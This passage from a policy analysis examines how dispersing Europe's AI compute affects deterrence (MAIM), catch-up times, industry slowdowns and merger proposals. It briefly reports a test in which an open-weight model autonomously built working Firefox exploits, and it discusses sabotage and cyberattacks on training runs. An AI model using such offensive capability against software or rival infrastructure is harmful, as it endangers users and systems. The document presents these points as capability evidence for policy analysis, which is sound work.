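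They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They think it already describes the position of the leading states, and they propose making it safer through measures such as stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building large data centres away from cities.

Dispersal weakens this threat, but less than it might seem. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each site it targets, and so a 90% chance of stopping a project with only one. Its chance of disabling all seven sites of a dispersed project would be only 48%, but its chance of disabling at least five would be 97%. If it disabled five when the run had 40 days of work left, the other two would need 140 days to finish, which would give the attacker time to strike again or negotiate.

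The calculation assumes that the attacker knows where every site is. A government that expected an attack could make the sites harder to find by using smaller ones. An attack on a project spread across four EU countries would also be an attack on four governments, whose allies might join them. Cyberattacks avoid some of these obstacles, because a single breach of the program that coordinates the run could disrupt every site.

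Several criticisms apply even to a project with one site. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) questions whether states could see enough of each other's progress to know when to act. Satellite images can show a growing data centre but not a better algorithm, so states might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, in response to research that may have no clear point of no return. If it waited until the model was finished, destroying the data centre might achieve little, because the developer could have copied the weights elsewhere. The target might also retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. Critics including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr,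 writing for RAND in 2025, doubted that the threat would produce stability.

The Iranian strikes offer only limited evidence on this. They show that a government will attack data centres belonging to an American company. But Iran was already at war, and a peacetime attack meant to stop a training run would be a much larger step. The known damage was to ordinary cloud services. The US military ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud but didn't disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations.

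People who think MAIM could prevent a reckless race have a reason to prefer a few large, visible sites. Those who think it would cause a war may prefer many, because a government gains less from striking first if the strike might not end the project. Publicly listing dispersed sites, as the EU does, may reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, because rivals can see that the sites aren't hidden.

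## Whether fragmentation slows or speeds dangerous capabilities

Spreading compute across regional sites could change both when a developer first builds a dangerous model and how long others take to follow. If regional sites get chips that the leading developers would otherwise have used, the first dangerous model may come later, but the tenth may come sooner because more developers have chips of their own.

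### Chips that frontier developers can't use

One argument is that fragmentation slows AI because the largest training runs need a lot of compute in one place and chips are scarce. A frontier developer can't use the chips in a regional site, so each new site leaves fewer for the next large run.

Developers need a single giant site less than this argument assumes, because linked sites can share a run and the leading developers don't seem to put most of their chips into any one run. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos model, the stage in which it learned from a huge body of data, used under 200 MW for about two months, a small part of the company's compute. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, 200 MW would run about 237,000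 H100-equivalents, which would perform roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. This is far below the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the growth trend implies for the largest run of December 2026, so either Patel's estimate is low or developers have used much of their recent growth in compute for other work.

The claim that chips are scarce is better supported. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

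But frontier developers can still get compute when it is scarce. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that compute typically costs $10–15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. A company earning that much can outbid almost anyone. If a European consortium buys 40,000 chips, a small cloud company is more likely to miss out than Anthropic.

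A chip in a regional site isn't really unavailable to frontier developers either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because many owners rent out remote access. Anthropic already rents a whole data centre from a competitor. Only the hours that the EU and the states buy are clearly unavailable to frontier developers, and the consortium can sell the rest.

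### Europe's share of the world's chips

Even if every European chip came from a frontier developer, the number would be small compared with the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the world's stock would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach 66 million.

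Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. By comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Compared with | H100-equivalents | All seven gigafactories at opening (220,000) as a share |
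|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million | 1.1% |
| World stock, end of 2026 (projected) | 53–66 million | 0.3–0.4% |
| Broadcom's shipments in one quarter of 2026 | 2 million | 11% |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 13% |

The world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, or about a third of a percent a day, so removing 220,000 chips would set it back by little more than a day. If all of them came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's compute had quadrupled again during 2026 as it did in 2025, the company would lose about 3% of its chips, or eight days' growth. The second phase is planned to have 600,000 chips, but by then the world's stock will probably be several times larger.

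AI compute is becoming more concentrated in the rest of the world while Europe spreads its sites out. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, while the EU has firmly committed €1 billion to gigafactories for five years of computing time.

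### Does European demand take chips or add them?

Extra orders take chips away from other buyers unless manufacturers respond by making more. Production looks close to fixed for the next two or three years. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a shortage of mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss limits the output of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Suppliers that far up the chain react slowly to demand for AI, and he doubted they would expand dramatically this year, next year or the year after.

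Most of the chips for the first phase of a European AI gigafactory would otherwise have gone to other buyers. By the second phase, manufacturers will have had more time to increase production, though Europe's orders are too small to affect their plans much.

The answer changes if the real shortage is electricity or building permits. A European site with its own grid connection could then run chips that would otherwise sit in a warehouse. American developers have more reason to want such sites as some US states move to restrict new data centres. Public purchases could also help get a site built, since lenders usually want a committed customer first. In that case the programme would add to the world's usable compute, and a frontier developer could end up renting part of it.

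Europe's fragmentation therefore slows the frontier by a few days at most, and may not slow it at all.

### How long a smaller cluster takes to catch up

The opposite argument is that more sites give more developers the means to build a dangerous model. Most of these developers would have much less compute than the leaders, but they could still catch up as training methods improve.

Suppose a leading developer uses C FLOP to train the first model with some dangerous capability. If training efficiency improves g-fold a year, the same result takes C/g a year later and C/gᵗ after t years. A developer whose cluster is k times smaller can manage that much once gᵗ equals k, which gives

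$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

With a tenth of the compute and a threefold yearly improvement, k is 10, g is 3, and the wait is 2.1 years.

But nobody knows g precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, finds a rate higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the rate is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, and adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten.

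MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives by far the highest figure. It looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, which is close to what matters here. But the overall rate depends on weights that the author chose subjectively. A commenter on the article's LessWrong version thought 60 was too high for catching up and 3 too low. A range of 3 to 10 seems reasonable, with 60 as an extreme:

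| Gap in compute | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 37-fold (Colossus 2 and a large gigafactory at opening) | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 11 months |
| 237-fold (a 200 MW run and a customer with 1,000 H100s) | 5 years | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |

The formula assumes that the smaller developer never buys another chip. If its compute grows h-fold a year, the wait becomes

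$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

Doubling its chips every year would cut the 2.1 years to 1.3.

It also measures the time needed to match one model, and by then the leaders will have moved on. Their training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a cluster that starts 10 times smaller than theirs and doesn't grow will be 50 times smaller a year later. That gap hardly matters if the danger is a fixed skill, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, but it matters a good deal for hacking, where defenders with newer models may already have found and fixed the flaws that an older model can exploit.

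Small clusters may also benefit less from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as compute grows, so a developer with a small cluster would have a lower g than the leaders and a longer wait than the table gives. This finding also rests partly on extrapolation, so it is a reason to distrust the short waits but not a sound basis for correcting them.

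### A check against Chinese developers

China offers a rough test of the formula. Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have at most 200 MW each, while Anthropic will have more than 5 GW by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

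If a Chinese developer triples its compute each year, a 12-month lag implies a g of about 8, which is within the usual range. A 6-month lag would imply a g of more than 200, which isn't believable.

Something other than better training methods must explain the shorter lags. Chinese developers can read published research and train their models on the outputs of American ones. The 25-fold gap may also be the wrong comparison. If Anthropic pretrained Mythos on less than 200 MW, a Chinese developer with 200 MW in total could come close to matching that run, although it would have far less compute for research. A European developer may therefore be limited less by the size of its largest training run, and more by a shortage of compute for everything else, than the table suggests.

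### Compute that doesn't need one giant site

Frontier developers use only a small share of their compute for final training runs, according to two estimates that cover different companies and years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel put the split at 50% for research, 10% for developing the model that the company releases, and 40% for inference (running finished models). Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half research and training, half inference. It had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs.

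The other uses are easier to divide among sites. An experiment might test a new design or a different mix of training data on a small model. Hundreds of these experiments can run in different buildings without exchanging anything until the researchers compare results. A few have to be large, though, to show whether an idea still works at scale.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, also divides well:

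1. The developer sends the current weights to several sites.
2. At each site, copies of the model attempt tasks such as writing a program or proving a theorem.
3. An automatic check scores each attempt.
4. The sites send the attempts and scores to a central cluster, which updates the weights and sends out a new version.

The second step can use a great deal of compute, but the copies don't have to exchange data while they work. They send back mostly text, which is tiny compared with the gradients exchanged in ordinary training. Kryś and colleagues therefore consider post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, particularly well suited to scattered hardware. But INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained this way on volunteers' machines, seems to perform worse than the model it started from, although the cause may be a flaw in the method rather than the distance between machines.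 Patel adds that generating more attempts doesn't necessarily make a model better.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are even easier to spread across sites, because each agent needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model and can share those chips with other agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon run at once if they use cheap models.

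Judging a scattered fleet by its largest training run may therefore understate its importance. By Epoch AI's central estimates, SpaceXAI had 615,000 H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, about the same as the second-phase minimum for all seven gigafactories. Europe's sites would struggle to train one model together, but they could run a single developer's experiments without the special links that multi-site training needs. They could also run a very large number of agents, including agents that do AI research.

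If AI agents come to do much of the research that improves AI, a compute threshold for training runs would miss most of that research. An authority would need to know the total compute that each developer uses for research across all sites.

### More developers, more rivalry, wider access

People who think fragmentation speeds up dangerous capabilities worry about competition as well as catching up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. More rivals might increase the pressure not to slow down.

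Whether new developers would make the leading ones hurry depends on how far behind the newcomers are. Anthropic has good reason to hurry if OpenAI is two months behind, but very little reason to hurry because of a company in Barcelona that is two years behind. Europe's sites are too small to support a close rival unless one developer can use most of them.

Rising compute prices also make it harder for new rivals to appear. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that as the best models earn more per chip, compute could become so expensive that a developer with no revenue has little chance of competing for it. Publicly funded compute is one of the few ways around this. Cheap hours on a public machine could become more valuable to a European start-up each year, which would give the programme a larger effect on competition than its share of the world's chips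 suggests.

Wider access to chips adds less to the danger than wider access to good models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, attacked the browser Firefox. The model identified flaws from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users, then built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, with no human help. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. Attacks at this price don't require a gigafactory, and a criminal can rent the chips from an ordinary cloud company.

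Chips matter more at the next stage, when somebody wants to improve an open model or run thousands of copies of it. Kryś and colleagues list decentralised training as one possible cause of wider access, alongside better algorithms, better hardware and training on other models' outputs. They think decentralised training would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped doing so. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can quickly adopt any technique that works for the small ones.

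### What Anthropic's delay achieved

If AI leaders wanted to slow down, they might find it easier to agree while only a few companies hold most of the compute. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed a slowdown within a day of Amodei's September 2026 essay. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells chips across the industry, had opposed one two days before. The quick response is some evidence that a small group can agree on a position quickly. But publicly backing an idea commits a company to very little, and the essay asked for government action that no company could deliver.

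At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that included speed limits on using AI to improve AI, but rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend.

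*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of what such measures would achieve. The six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Such a small effect makes sense because so little compute goes into final runs. Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting during the delay, and the run will then use what they learn.

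Making developers wait before they use a new model for AI research would slow progress more. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) found a similar effect on the arrival of superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and the model's results are very uncertain.

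Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that each company uses for AI research. A cap would cover the experiments that a pretraining delay does not restrict, but it would be harder to check because a delay concerns one conspicuous event. To enforce a cap, inspectors would have to add up the compute a company uses for research across all the sites it owns or rents, and separate it from the compute used for customers. This would become harder with each additional site and landlord.

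### Who has to join a slowdown

Anthropic's six-week delay shows why a company would rather not act alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The company gave up a large part of any lead in exchange for a few days. If all the leading companies had stopped for the same six weeks, none would have fallen behind the others.

An agreement doesn't have to include everyone, though. It has to include everyone who could catch up before it ends. If the leaders stop for T years and an outsider continues with the same chips, the outsider catches up if it has more than 1/gᵀ of the leaders' compute:

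| Length of the slowdown | Smallest outsider that could catch up, g = 3 | Smallest outsider that could catch up, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58% of the leaders' compute | 32% |
| 2 years | 11% | 1% |
| 3 years | 4% | 0.1% |

This assumes that the slowdown is a complete stop and that methods keep improving at the same rate. Methods would probably improve more slowly, because the leaders make many of the discoveries, so the real thresholds would be higher.

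Fragmentation threatens long agreements most. For a six-month slowdown, covering a handful of companies might be enough, and Europe's scattered sites would be irrelevant. For a three-year slowdown, the list of companies to cover would be much longer. A large gigafactory at its opening size has just under 3% as many chips as Colossus 2, so it would be on the list if g were 10 and just off it if g were 3.

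Amodei hopes that pacing can greatly reduce the risks without stopping development. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore that China would probably have to take part. On that view, the number of American or European companies is a secondary problem, because a treaty between two governments could bind any number of companies, provided inspectors could find their chips.

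When only a few companies hold the compute, they can agree on a slowdown more easily, but they could just as easily agree to resist one, and each has a lot of revenue to lose from a slowdown.

### One joint project or several

Some people want to go further and merge the leading developers into a single project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up running one, because no private company could keep its secrets from hostile states or be trusted with superintelligence.

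Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examined that idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They thought a merger would end the race among Western companies but might make China race harder. A single project could be easier to guard and would get more government help, but would also be a more tempting target. They leaned against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate too much power, and thought improving whichever arrangement comes about would be more useful than pushing for one.

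A merger could also bring the first dangerous model closer. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five largest developers together had 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 3.5 times as many as OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year and g is between 3 and 10, a single developer would take four to six months to reach the same position, so the merged project could be that much further along if it used all the chips well. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a lack of chips isn't the only thing that limits these companies.

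The merged project could spend its months-long lead on testing, while the nearest competitor caught up, instead of using it to go faster. Supporters of a single project count on it making that choice. Critics ask who could force it to once no independent developer is left to compare it with. A national project would also be an obvious target for the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect from rival states.

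Market forces may settle part of the argument by concentrating compute in a few companies. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40–50% of the compute added in 2027.

A joint European project would consolidate AI development within Europe, but it would add a competitor worldwide by turning many small users into one large developer. That might still be worthwhile if it gave European governments a say in negotiations over the pace of AI.

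### Small firms, a European developer and today's leaders

Scattered European sites for small companies have almost no effect on dangerous capabilities. A firm that uses 1,000 chips to adapt an open model is years away from matching a frontier training run, and it could rent the same chips elsewhere. It takes only as many chips from the leading developers as the world adds in minutes. Planners can therefore decide whether to spread out sites for these users based on cost and convenience.

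A European frontier developer would be a more serious concern. With all 220,000 opening chips, it would have about 3% of what OpenAI may have by the end of 2026, so it would trail the leaders and have little effect on when the first dangerous model arrives. The next one would probably arrive sooner, though. How much that matters depends on whether the developer publishes its weights, which would give everyone the capability at once, and whether it would join a slowdown. EuroHPC could require developers to withhold their weights and agree to join a slowdown as conditions of large allocations of computing time.

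Fragmentation could noticeably slow today's leaders. On the same assumptions as for the merger, splitting the largest developer in half would set each half back by two or three months, a longer delay than Anthropic's six weeks is likely to achieve. But the delay would happen only once, and afterwards one more company near the front would have to agree before anyone could safely slow down. If the leaders meant what they said in September, an agreement among a few of them could delay progress for longer than a break-up would. Otherwise, the two or three months from a break-up might be the only delay available.
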